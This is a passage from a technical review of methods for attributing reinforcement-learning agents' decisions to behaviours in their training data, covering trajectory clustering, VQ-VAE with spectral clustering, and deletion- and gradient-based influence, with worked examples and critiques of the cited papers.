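Offline datasets often mix recordings from several agents, and sometimes we want to know which agent a habit came from. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Du and Hu, 2026) groups whole trajectories by the policy that produced them. The details and results below come from a preprint of the same name by Hu, Wang and Du (2025).

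The method looks for K imitators and an assignment of trajectories to imitators that together make the recorded actions as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\theta,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_{ij}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log P(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t},\theta_j)$$

Here θ_j holds the weights of imitator j, and w_ij is 1 if trajectory i belongs to imitator j and 0 otherwise. Each trajectory belongs to exactly one imitator. PG-Kmeans starts with random groups of trajectories, then alternates between training an imitator on each group and moving each trajectory to the imitator that predicts it best, until no trajectory moves. This took fewer than 20 rounds in the experiments. An alternative, CAAE, gives each trajectory an embedding that helps a single shared network predict the actions, and pulls each embedding towards the nearest of several learned centres.

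The objective adds up the steps instead of averaging their embeddings, so a short difference still counts in a long trajectory. Suppose two imitators agree on 985 steps of a recording, but on the other 15, the first gives each recorded action a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. The 985 steps cancel out, and the recording is 9¹⁵ times as likely under the first imitator. This works only if the imitators have learned different habits, which they don't always do.

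The preprint's measure of success is normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the groups match the true policies exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated. The last column shows the result of grouping the trajectories by total reward instead of behaviour.

| Task | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | Total reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
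| Ant | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Takeball | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Diagonal | 0.92 | 0.87 | – |
| Extra | 0.02 | 0.43 | – |
| Pathfollowing | 0.12 | 0.15 | – |

The top four tasks use simulated bodies, and the rest are small worlds that the researchers designed. Ant provides much stronger evidence than HalfCheetah, where total reward separates the two sources almost as well as the method does. Hu, Wang and Du also tried an ordinary autoencoder followed by K-means, which is close to Deshmukh and colleagues' method of embedding and clustering. It scored at most 0.10 on any task. Such clusters may still capture something other than which policy was acting, but the result shows that similar embeddings needn't come from similar policies.

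Both algorithms failed in Pathfollowing, where the policies disagree only near the start. One imitator could predict all of them with little error, so the algorithms didn't have to separate them to keep the error low. In Extra, two of the three experts sometimes take nearly identical routes. The researchers examined CAAE more closely on these two tasks and found that lower training error didn't go with better groups, so someone who didn't know the correct groups couldn't have told a good result from a bad one.

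Sometimes more than one grouping fits the data. Suppose one submarine goes up and another goes left in the same state, while a third never reaches that state and otherwise plays like both. If each policy always takes the same action in a given state, the first two must have different policies, but the third could belong with either. Hu, Wang and Du show that the general problem is equivalent to colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, which can have many solutions. If a method then removes one group and retrains the agent, the result may depend on which solution it found.

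Grouping by policy also can't divide a single agent's play into behaviours. One policy produced the agent's patrols, fights and trips for air, so they all belong in the same group. To separate them, we would have to let the assignment change partway through a trajectory, which would make the objective much like CompILE's.

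## How are behaviours discovered and matched to single decisions?

Explaining a single action by a behaviour requires a behaviour label for every recorded step and a way to compare a new action with the labelled steps. To label the recordings, Rishav and colleagues first use a neural network to replace each step with one of a limited set of codes. They then build a graph in which codes that often follow one another have strong links, and cut the graph into groups, each of which counts as a behaviour. To compare a new action, they train an imitator on each behaviour and check which imitator comes closest to the agent's action.

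Unlike the encoders that Deshmukh and colleagues chose, the network reads states and actions but no rewards, so it can label recordings that don't include any. But it may well treat surfacing with five divers and surfacing with six the same, even though surfacing with five loses a diver.

A March 2025 preprint describes tests in three environments. Rishav and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version that September in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with tests in four environments and comparisons with other methods.

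### From steps to codes

The network is a *vector-quantised variational autoencoder*, or VQ-VAE. An autoencoder is trained to compress its input into an embedding and then reconstruct the input, or something closely related, from that embedding. Before the reconstruction, a VQ-VAE replaces the embedding with the most similar entry in a *codebook*, a table of embeddings that the network learns during training. This replacement is called vector quantisation. If the codebook has 128 entries, the network represents every moment of play with one of 128 codes.

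In the preprint, the encoder is a transformer that reads up to 60 pairs of states and actions. For each step t it produces an embedding z_t, using only that step and the earlier ones in the same sequence. (A *causal mask* hides the later steps, because the network has to learn to predict them.) The method then looks up the nearest code:

$$q(z_t) = \arg\min_{c_i \in \mathcal{C}} \lVert z_t - c_i \rVert^2$$

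Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the codebook contained only (1, 0) and (0, 1). A step with the embedding (0.9, 0.2) is at a squared distance of 0.05 from (1, 0) and 1.45 from (0, 1), so it becomes (1, 0). A step at (0.7, 0.1) also becomes (1, 0), which removes the small difference between the two embeddings.

The decoder, also a transformer, receives the codes and predicts the states that come next. Early in training it often gets the true previous states to work from, and later it has to rely more on its own predictions. Training minimises

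$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vq}}$$

where α is a weight and the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k} \lVert s_t - \hat{s}_t \rVert^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{vq}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_t - \text{sg}(c_q) \rVert^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \text{sg}(z_t) - c_q \rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstruction loss is the error in the predicted states ŝ_t. The other loss keeps embeddings and codes close together. Its two terms always have the same value (0.05 each for the step at (0.9, 0.2)) but different gradients. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the training algorithm treats whatever is in the brackets as fixed. So the term with sg(c_q) moves the embedding towards its code, and the term with sg(z_t) moves the code towards the embedding.

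The decoder predicts states, whereas methods such as CompILE use their codes to predict actions. A code is therefore useful to this network if it helps predict the next few pictures, whether or not the agent chose what happens in them. An exploding submarine changes the picture considerably, which may be why one of the Seaquest clusters turned out to be "agent killed". Conversely, a climb with an empty tank and a climb to avoid a shark lead to similar pictures apart from the gauge and the shark. The loss adds up errors over the whole picture, and the gauge covers little of it. The network could therefore give both climbs the same code with almost no increase in the loss, although they have different explanations.

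### From codes to a graph

Each embedding carries information about the preceding steps, so the same behaviour can receive different codes when those steps differ slightly. For this reason, Rishav and colleagues didn't treat each code as a behaviour. The graph is meant to group the codes that belong to the same behaviour.

Every code is a point in the graph, and the weight of the link from code i to code j is

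$$w_{ij} = \text{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda\,\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

The count is the normalised frequency with which code j directly follows code i in the recordings. The setting λ controls how much the distance between the two codes matters. The researchers wanted both the count and the distance because, with transitions alone, small variations can split one behaviour into several clusters, and two different behaviours that regularly follow each other can end up in the same cluster. Distance alone would ignore the order of events.

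The method adds the weights in both directions, S_ij = w_ij + w_ji, and arranges the results in a matrix called the *Laplacian*:

$$L = D - S, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j S_{ij}$$

To see what this matrix is good for, give each code i a number x_i. Then

$$x^{\top} L\, x = \sum_{i<j} S_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

This sum is small only if strongly linked codes have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues spread the codes out along a line while keeping the sum as small as possible. Giving every code the same number makes the sum zero, so the smallest eigenvalue is always zero. If the graph has two parts with no links between them, giving each part its own number also makes the sum zero, so the second eigenvalue is zero too. Weak links between the parts make the second eigenvalue small but positive.

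The number of small eigenvalues is therefore the number of groups. The method finds the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues and takes the number of eigenvalues below that gap as the number of behaviours, k. It then groups the codes with K-means, using the eigenvectors as coordinates. This procedure is called *spectral clustering*.

### Four codes and two behaviours

Suppose Seaquest needed only four codes: A for moving up, B for waiting at the surface, C for lining up with an enemy and D for firing. We leave out distance for now by setting λ to zero. The transitions give links of 0.8 between A and B, 0.1 between B and C, and 0.8 between C and D, so the codes form a chain. The Laplacian is

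$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.8 & 0.9 & -0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.1 & 0.9 & -0.8 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.8 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.094, 1.6 and 1.706. The gaps between them are 0.094, 1.506 and 0.106, and the largest comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two behaviours. The eigenvector for 0.094 is about (0.53, 0.47, −0.47, −0.53), which puts A and B on one side and C and D on the other. If a recording runs A, A, B, B, B, C, D, C, D, D, the method labels the first five steps as surfacing and the other five as fighting. Alternating between lining up and firing doesn't create any boundaries.

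The rule always finds a largest gap, even when the behaviours hardly differ. Raising the middle link from 0.1 to 0.7 makes it almost as strong as the others, so there is little reason to cut the chain there. The gaps are now 0.44, 1.16 and 0.96, but the rule still returns two behaviours. Someone using the method should check the ratio of the largest gap to the second largest, which here has fallen from 14 to 1.2.

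Spectral clustering normally uses the eigenvectors of the k smallest eigenvalues, including the eigenvector for zero, which has the same value for every code and so has no effect. The recipe in the preprint instead uses k eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, one more of these than normal. In this tiny graph, the additional eigenvector would tip K-means very slightly towards pairing A with D and B with C. It should do less harm in a graph of 128 codes.

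### A sign that points the wrong way

A more serious problem is that the formula for the link weights adds the squared distance between two codes. Less similar codes therefore get stronger links, and spectral clustering groups codes with strong links. This contradicts Rishav and colleagues' statement that the distance term makes sure behaviours with similar representations end up in the same group.

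We can see the effect by placing the four codes at A = 0, B = 0.2, C = 1 and D = 1.2, so that the two surfacing codes are close together and so are the two fighting codes. Distance now agrees with the transitions, which should make the result clearer. The table below gives the links for λ = 0.6, the preprint's value for Seaquest. For comparison, the last column replaces the squared distance with exp(−‖c_i − c_j‖²), a common similarity measure that falls as the distance grows.

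| Codes | Squared distance | Transitions only | Formula in the preprint | With a falling term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.95 |
| C and D | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.95 |
| B and C | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| A and C | 1.00 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.44 |
| B and D | 1.00 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.44 |
| A and D | 1.44 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.28 |

Under the preprint's formula, the strongest link joins moving up with firing, even though they never directly follow each other and are the furthest apart. The eigenvalues are 0, 3.71, 4.10 and 5.57. The largest gap comes right after the zero, so the method finds only one behaviour. If we ask for two, it pairs each surfacing code with a fighting code. With the falling term, the eigenvalues are 0, 1.83, 4.79 and 4.99, and the method recovers surfacing and fighting as separate behaviours.

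The codes in the real experiments have 128 numbers each, so distance can easily outweigh transition frequency. Two codes that differ by only 0.1 in every number have a squared distance of 1.28, while a normalised transition frequency can't exceed 1.

The formula needs a term that shrinks towards zero as the distance between codes grows. If we only changed the plus to a minus, distant codes would have negative links, and the sum above would no longer be a sensible quantity to minimise.

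The error may be only in the write-up, since the stated aim is clear and a programmer using a standard similarity function would have avoided it without noticing. If the code does follow the formula, the published clusters came from a graph that grouped dissimilar codes together.

In the maze, the method sorted 16 codes into 12 groups, so the largest gap between eigenvalues must have been near the top of the list. The preprint's formula would put it there if four codes lay far from all the others, because it gives a distant code strong links to all the others, and therefore a large eigenvalue. This is only a small hint, because other graphs could produce the same pattern.

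The researchers tuned λ with readability in mind. In the maze, the value they chose also gave the largest number of clusters. People who looked at the clusters could make sense of them partly because of this tuning, so their readability is only weak evidence that the graph worked or that the formula is right.

### Matching an action to a behaviour

Once every recorded step has a label, the researchers use the entire dataset to train the policy whose actions they want to explain. They also train an imitator M_k on the segments of each behaviour k. To explain an action, they give the current state to all the imitators and choose the behaviour whose imitator responds most like the policy.

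In HalfCheetah, where an action is a list of d = 6 torques, they compare the policy's action a with each imitator's prediction â_k using the mean squared error:

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(a_i - \hat{a}_{k,i}\right)^2$$

Suppose, for example, that there are only two torques and the policy applies (0.6, −0.2). The imitator for bounding predicts (0.5, −0.2), with an error of 0.005, and the imitator for leaping predicts (0.6, 0.2), with an error of 0.08. The method therefore attributes the action to bounding.

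In Seaquest and the maze, the agent chooses from a list of C actions. There the method compares the policy's probabilities p_a with each imitator's probabilities p_k, using the cross-entropy:

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \left[-\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_{a,j} \log p_{k,j}\right]$$

This is lowest when the imitator's probabilities exactly match the policy's. It rises steeply when an imitator gives a very low probability to an action the policy might take, which can lead to odd attributions. Suppose the submarine is short of air and the policy prefers UP but isn't certain.

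| | UP | FIRE | LEFT | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| Surfacing imitator | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| Exploration imitator | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.03 |

The method attributes the action to exploration, although the surfacing imitator is more than twice as likely to go up. It would choose surfacing if the policy gave UP a probability of 0.8 and the other two actions 0.1 each, or if it ignored the policy's probabilities and compared only how likely each imitator was to choose UP. The preprint is inconsistent about which comparison it uses. Its formula uses the policy's whole distribution, but its account of the experiments describes comparing the predictions with observed actions. The difference matters most when the policy is hesitant, and using the whole distribution favours imitators that spread their probability across actions.

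The match also rests on very little evidence. The encoder reads up to 60 steps to find behaviours, but the matching in the preprint's examples uses only the last frame, and the researchers show the earlier frames only as background for the reader. If a climb for air and a dodge look alike in that frame, the imitators cannot tell them apart.

Hu and colleagues sort whole trajectories with PG-Kmeans, which avoids this by combining the evidence from every step. Matching the last few actions instead of one would be a simple improvement, as long as the agent had not changed its behaviour during those actions.

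Another difficulty is that the method applies every imitator to every state without checking whether the state resembles those the imitator was trained on. An imitator trained only on submarines going up with an empty tank may output UP on any screen, in which case it will also match a climb with a full tank.

Such a check would be easy to add. The encoder can already turn the current sequence into a code, and every code belongs to a behaviour, so we can label the same moment independently by its code and by its closest imitator. If both labels are surfacing, we can be more confident in the result, but if the code belongs to fighting and the closest imitator to surfacing, the explanation should at least mention the conflict.

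According to the preprint, matching helps to show where the policy learned its action, but a resemblance can't show that without retraining.

### The behaviours it found

For the preprint, Rishav and colleagues took the Seaquest and HalfCheetah recordings from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. They describe the agents in these recordings as partly trained, having reached up to a third of the best performance. They built the maze themselves, with lava and two goals, so that they could see clearly different behaviours.

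| | Maze | Seaquest | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest input sequence | 50 steps | 60 steps | 50 steps |
| Codes | 16 | 128 | 128 |
| λ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Behaviours | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The researchers tried codebooks of 16, 32, 64 and 128 codes in the maze. All four predicted states about equally well, but the larger codebooks had more codes that the network hardly used, so they chose 16. In HalfCheetah, 128 codes gave the best usage, and they used that number for difficult environments in general.

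With 16 codes and 12 behaviours, at least eight of the behaviours in the maze must consist of a single code, so the graph can have contributed very little there. The grouping depends much more on the graph in Seaquest, where an average behaviour contains about 13 codes. A clean result in the maze therefore tests the codebook more than the graph, even though behaviours are easiest to check by eye in the maze.

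The Seaquest experiment used 900 sequences. If each has 60 steps and each step covers four frames, as the settings suggest, a sequence lasts four seconds and the whole dataset about an hour. Each of the ten imitators then gets an average of 5,400 training steps, and those for rare behaviours get far fewer.

A four-second sequence is long enough to recognise a dodge, but it may be too short to show the purpose of a longer manoeuvre. Several consecutive sequences can have the same label, so a labelled behaviour can last longer than four seconds, but the encoder processes only four seconds at a time. If a submarine stays down because it picked up five divers over the past two minutes, the only evidence of this in the encoder's input is what is still on the screen.

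Short sequences can also produce clusters that don't match real behaviours. One of the ten HalfCheetah clusters is labelled "initial states of sequence". This could refer to the start of an episode, when the simulated animal begins to move. But the encoder has no history at the start of any sequence, so the first few embeddings after every cut may look alike for that reason alone. In that case the cluster would be an effect of cutting the recordings every 50 steps, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

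The following table sorts all 32 labels by how much they would explain to a reader.

| | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or outcome | filling oxygen; agent killed | preparing to jump; recovering from a fall | crossing lava; reaching a goal |
| Movement | left; right; down; firing on the spot | running on hind legs; leaping (2 clusters); bounding (3); braking between gaits | moving forward; running into a wall; stuck at a wall |
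| Unspecific | exploration (3); transition | start of the sequence | exploration (5); transition (2) |

Only six of the labels name a purpose or an outcome, and 12 are unspecific. Three Seaquest clusters share the label "exploration variety", so the reader learns almost nothing when the method attributes an action to one of them. The researchers think the labels are poor because the players were only partly trained. If they are right, recordings of skilled players would give better labels, but people often want an explanation because an agent is not yet behaving well.

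Movement labels can be accurate without explaining much. The label "moving left" describes the action LEFT, but a person who asks why the submarine went left already knows that it did.

The submarine that goes up with its tank almost empty is hard to match to these clusters, because they have labels for moving left, right and down but none for moving up. The climb could belong to "filling oxygen", to the transition cluster or to one of the exploration clusters. If the oxygen cluster consists mostly of waiting at the surface, its imitator may never have learned to go up, and the method would have to attribute the climb to another cluster.

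The cluster descriptions also vary within the preprint. HalfCheetah's cluster 1 is running on the hind legs in the list of behaviours but on the front legs in the caption of a sample sequence. Obstacle avoidance in Seaquest and slow walking in HalfCheetah appear in the text but not in the list. The researchers found the meaning of one maze cluster hard to verify, yet they gave it a definite label, "stuck at obstacle/wall". These discrepancies are small, and the front legs may be a typing error, but they suggest that the labels are one group's reading of the clips. It would help to know whether other viewers would choose the same labels.

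### Noisy boundaries

A label changes as soon as the agent's action no longer fits the cluster, which the preprint presents as a strength. The method therefore registers a real change in behaviour quickly, but nothing prevents a label from changing for a single step and then changing back.

If the labels are right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a 15-step climb comes out as one unbroken segment only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). In the other cases, stray labels split it or trim its ends. The graph reduces this problem because codes that often alternate are likely to end up in the same behaviour, but unlike the changepoint methods, it doesn't penalise boundaries. A small penalty for each change of label would remove most of the stray labels, but also some behaviours that really are very short.

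The researchers suggest that future work replace the graph-cutting step with a graph neural network, which learns from the links between items. This might group the codes better, but HalfCheetah's gait changes gradually, so there would still be no definite boundary between one gait and the next.

### Comparisons with other methods

The preprint reports that the attributions had "high accuracy" in all three environments. It supports this with examples, such as shooting sequences in Seaquest that the method attributed to the shooting cluster, but gives no percentage and does not define a correct attribution. Defining one would require someone to decide independently which behaviour each action belonged to.

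In the published version, Rishav and colleagues also report that their method beats trajectory-level baselines across four environments on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence. The abstract gives no figures for the size of the advantage.

Fidelity needs the most careful comparison, because a method that picks the best of several imitators has a head start. Imagine ten imitators that each choose one of Seaquest's 18 actions at random. At least one of them will agree with the policy in

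$$1 - \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{10} \approx 44\%$$

of states, although none of them has learned anything. A measure that rewards agreement between the policy and the selected imitator would give this collection a respectable score. A fair test would give the baseline the same number of imitators, or compare the behaviours with random groups of segments of the same sizes. If the random groups did nearly as well, most of the fidelity would come from the selection.

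Whole episodes are a weak baseline in Seaquest. Any method that cuts them up will give more specific answers, so beating them might show only that shorter segments are better. The 30-step windows that Deshmukh and colleagues used are harder to beat, and doing so would show that it helps to put the boundaries where the behaviour changes.

The same applies to human preference. People may prefer a short clip of a submarine filling its tank to a recording of a whole game because the clip is easier to watch, and they would probably prefer it even if the action had nothing to do with oxygen. Researchers could test whether people prefer the right clip by showing them clips of equal length, some from the attributed behaviour and some from others. Clusters can look compact in the embeddings that produced them and still mix several behaviours on the screen, so the most convincing measure of coherence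 would use information the network was not given, such as viewers' descriptions of the clips.

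## Does removing a behaviour from the data show that it caused a decision?

A behaviour *resembles* a decision if a model of that behaviour would choose the same action. It *influences* the decision if the agent would have acted differently without that behaviour in its training data. Retraining the agent without the behaviour tests influence directly, but the result depends on how we remove the behaviour, what else is in the data, and randomness in training.

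### When the closest match isn't the cause

Suppose the submarine is low on air and the agent goes up. Its training data include surfacing recordings, in which submarines went up with a low tank, and bursting recordings, in which submarines kept firing with a low tank until they exploded. The agent's estimates of future reward might look like this:

| Training data | Value of UP | Value of FIRE | Choice |
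|---|---|---|---|
| all recordings | 60 | 20 | UP |
| without surfacing | 55 | 20 | UP |
| without bursting | 60 | 75 | FIRE |

Without the surfacing recordings, the agent still goes up, because other recordings show submarines reaching the surface while dodging sharks. Without the bursting recordings, its only examples of firing come from fights with a full tank, so it fires. Deletion therefore attributes the decision to go up to bursting, not surfacing. Matching by imitators would attribute it to surfacing and rule out bursting, because an imitator of the bursting submarines predicts FIRE.

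In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained an agent in the driving simulator CARLA. The agent stores its action values in a table, so the researchers could replay its training log exactly, leaving out any updates they chose. In one state, the agent steered left and braked instead of accelerating straight ahead, and its values favoured this choice by 6.14. The researchers then left out one update, from a training run in which accelerating straight ahead had taken the car off the road. The margin fell to −1.49 and the agent went straight. A model that imitated that experience would have predicted accelerating straight ahead, but the experience led the agent to avoid that action.

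In another test, Irfan and colleagues kept the update and removed only the penalty for leaving the road. The margin was then 0.48, so the penalty accounted for 5.66 of the total change of 7.63. The rest came from the step's other reward and from the run ending at that step.

They examined 47 decisions this way. In 46 of them, leaving out or neutralising a small group of bad experiences, often just one, made the agent switch to the specific alternative action they were comparing with its choice. In 29 of those cases, the group consisted of earlier attempts at that alternative in the same state. Leaving out the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed a decision, but this control is easy to pass when the agent uses a table, because updates for one state have little effect on distant ones. Many of the agent's choices were also nearly ties, which makes them easy to reverse.

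### TREX and the expert's copies

*TREX* applies deletion to agents with two objectives, such as running fast and saving energy. The user states a preference as a pair of weights, so (0.75, 0.25) favours speed. The aim is to find which behaviours produce the agent's trade-off at a given preference.

The method starts with a trained expert, which plays 25 episodes of up to 500 steps under each of three preferences, taking a random action 5% of the time. It cuts the episodes into pieces, embeds each piece with the expert's transformer and groups the embeddings with K-means. It then trains a smaller policy to imitate the expert using all the pieces, and another for each cluster using all the pieces except those in that cluster.

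The pieces are 20-step windows that overlap by five steps, although the paper calls them "semantically meaningful temporal segments". A window in the middle of an episode shares five steps with each neighbour, or ten of its 20 steps in total. If the copies train on these overlapping windows, deleting a window leaves half of its steps in the data whenever both neighbours belong to other clusters.

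For each objective i, TREX compares the total reward of the full copy, R_k, with that of the copy trained without cluster c:

$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R_k^i - R_c^i}{R_k^i}, \qquad \text{RAS}(c) = \left|\,w_1\Delta R^1 - w_2\Delta R^2\,\right|$$

The reward attribution score (RAS) is high when deleting a behaviour from the data shifts the balance between the objectives. The experiments used three simulated robots. HalfCheetah and Swimmer trade speed against energy, and Ant has to cover distance in two directions. The clearest shifts occurred in HalfCheetah with equal weights on speed and energy. The last column below is the average of the other two, which is the total that a user with these weights cares about.

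| Copy trained on | Speed reward | Energy reward | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all windows | 1,781 | 2,129 | 1,955 |
| all but cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | 2,100 |
| all but cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | 2,105 |
| all but cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | 1,816 |

The clips from cluster 0 show short, slow hops, so it makes sense that the robot ran faster without them. (The discussion section reverses this result, describing a fall in speed and an improvement in energy saving.) But the robot also ran faster without cluster 1, which the paper describes, like cluster 2, as long, fast strides. Two of the three deletions also raised the weighted total. Those behaviours may have been making the copy perform worse, or the first copy may just have turned out badly.

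We can't tell which, because the paper gives one figure per policy and no spread across training runs. The gap between the expert and its full copy gives some idea of the error. For Swimmer at (0.25, 0.75), the expert's speed reward was 51.3 and the copy's was 69.8, a difference of 18.5 with nothing deleted. Deleting a cluster changed the copy's reward by at most 19.5.

Some effects were much larger. For Ant at the same preference, deleting one cluster cut the distance reward in the favoured direction by 61%, from 2,385 to 939. In that cluster's clips, the robot moved quickly in roughly that direction. Deleting a cluster in which the robot stood still changed almost nothing.

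An important behaviour can also have a score near zero. With equal weights, deleting one Ant cluster lowered the two rewards by 14% and 13%, but its RAS was 0.004 because the losses almost cancel. The paper defends this by arguing that a loss in both objectives may just mean poorer training data. That is reasonable for a measure of trade-offs, but someone looking for the behaviours that keep the robot moving would overlook this one. The scores also aren't comparable between robots, because those printed for HalfCheetah leave out the weights.

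TREX measures total reward, so it doesn't explain why an agent took a particular action. Its recordings also come from the finished expert rather than from the expert's training data, so it isn't trajectory attribution in the strict sense.

### The missing link

When we delete a complete episode, every remaining recording still runs to its real end. But if we delete a segment from the middle of an episode, the part before the gap stops early and the part after it starts partway through, so the result depends on how the learning algorithm handles the gap.

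Take a chain of four states in which the agent moves from s₁ to s₄ and then earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, each state is worth 0.9 times the next one:

$$V(s_4)=1,\quad V(s_3)=0.9,\quad V(s_2)=0.81,\quad V(s_1)=0.729$$

Suppose that in s₁ the agent could also stop and collect 0.5. It continues, because continuing is worth 0.729. Then we delete the step from s₂ to s₃. If unknown values start at zero, s₂ is now worth 0, and so is continuing from s₁ to s₂. The agent therefore stops and takes the 0.5. The deleted step appears responsible for a decision the agent makes one step earlier.

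The deleted step is responsible in a sense, because without it the agent has no evidence that the route leads anywhere. But deleting any other step in the chain would also have made the agent stop. Someone who deleted only the middle step might conclude that it taught the agent something special, when it was just one of four steps the agent needed.

The result also depends on the treatment of the gap:

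| Treatment of the missing step | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing deleted | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| unknown values start at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| unknown values start at 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| the program joins the loose ends | 0.81 | – | 0.9 | 1 |

The case in the last row can happen by accident. If a program stores an episode as a list of states and we delete s₂, the next state after s₁ becomes s₃, and the route looks shorter than it was. In the last two rows, deleting part of the evidence for carrying on makes carrying on look better.

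Irfan and colleagues encountered the starting-value problem in a small game where the agent walks along a cliff. In full training, the value of stepping right from the start, over the edge, fell to −109. When they left out the updates that recorded falls, that value stayed at its starting point of 0. Every move in the game has a negative reward, so 0 was higher than the values learned for other moves, and the agent kept walking off the cliff until time ran out. A neural network has no blank entries like these. It estimates the missing value from similar states, and we can't easily predict that estimate.

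Neutralising a step by removing its reward keeps the trajectory intact, but it reveals the step's influence only if the agent learns from that reward. In FrozenLake, falling into a hole ends the run with a reward of 0, so there is no penalty to remove. Neutralising the falls changed nothing, whereas leaving them out of the data changed the preferred action in one state.

How much damage a missing window does also depends on the learning algorithm. The copies in *TREX* are decision transformers, which receive the total future reward as an input at each step, so they don't have to pass values back from later steps to earlier ones. A missing window should damage them less, provided that the program adds up the rewards before it deletes anything.

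### When behaviours overlap

Deleting one cluster at a time misses redundant behaviours. To see what detecting them requires, let f be 1 if the agent goes up and 0 if it doesn't, and consider two groups of recordings, A and B.

| Training data | f if either group is enough | f if the agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| only A | 1 | 0 |
| only B | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

A common way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which adds the groups in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. Here it gives A and B half the credit each in both cases, so it recognises that they matter but hides the difference between a spare and a necessity. We can recover that difference from the interaction

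$$f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing)$$

which is −1 when either group is enough and +1 when the agent needs both. But this requires a policy trained without both groups. With eight clusters there are 28 pairs, and nothing guarantees that a lesson appears in only two of them.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* tries to estimate interactions with less computation. It fits a kernel regression to its results on random subsets. This flexible curve can represent trajectories that help or cancel each other. The paper reports a 50% better correlation with leave-one-out results than earlier methods. Leave-one-out is a slightly odd test for a method meant to capture interactions, because removing one trajectory at a time assigns no importance to either of two interchangeable ones. A better test would be to delete several trajectories together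 and compare the resulting loss with the prediction.

### Luck, and the price of excluding it

Two training runs on the same data can produce different agents. Suppose that retraining on the full data would change a certain decision 20% of the time, just by chance. If we delete eight clusters in turn, none of which matters, and train one policy each time, the chance that at least one deletion appears to change the decision is

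$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$$

if the runs are independent. Starting every run from the same initial weights, as Deshmukh and colleagues did, may reduce the variation, but deleting data still changes which examples the network sees at each moment.

An attempt to reproduce the original results repeated the procedure with five random seeds. In Seaquest, the leading cluster received 60% of the attributions on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. In the grid-world, the average was 50%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. An explanation from a single run could easily have pointed to a different cluster.

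A fair experiment would retrain the agent several times on each of three datasets: the full data, the data without the behaviour, and the data without an equal number of randomly chosen segments. The behaviour has influence if the decision changes clearly more often when the behaviour is removed than in the other two cases. The random deletions are needed because training on less data can change a decision, whichever segments are removed. Irfan and colleagues didn't make this comparison for their most dramatic result, in which the agent trained on all the data reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting points and the agent trained without any bad experiences reached it from none. They had left out about 22% of that stage's updates, and they acknowledge that the smaller number of updates may explain part of the drop.

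The computing time needed for retraining grows quickly. The *TREX* tables cover 42 policies, of which nine are copies of the expert and 33 are trained with one cluster missing. Training policies with each pair of clusters missing as well would bring the total to 93, and training each policy with five seeds would bring it to 465. *TREX* already saves computing time by using smaller networks than the expert's, but as a result its copies don't fully match the expert.

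### Estimating influence without retraining

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu and colleagues apply their gradient method to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used online algorithm that alternates between collecting experience and learning from it. In most of the paper's standard tests, each round produces 2,048 records. Each record covers one step and contains the state, action and reward, the action's probability, and estimates of the state's value and the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average.

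Every record pushes the network's weights in some direction. To explain an action a in a state s, the researchers calculate the direction that would make log π(a | s) larger, and check whether the record pushes the same way:

$$I_i = \sum_{j} \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_j, z_i) \big\rangle, \qquad f(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The sum covers the updates in the round that use record z_i, and 𝓛 is the objective that PPO maximizes. Suppose a network has two weights and the target's gradient is (2, 1). A record with gradient (1, 1) scores 2 + 1 = 3, so it made the action more likely, while one with gradient (−1, 1) scores −2 + 1 = −1, so it made the action less likely. A second version replaces f with an estimate of whether the policy is improving, to find records that help or harm learning in general.

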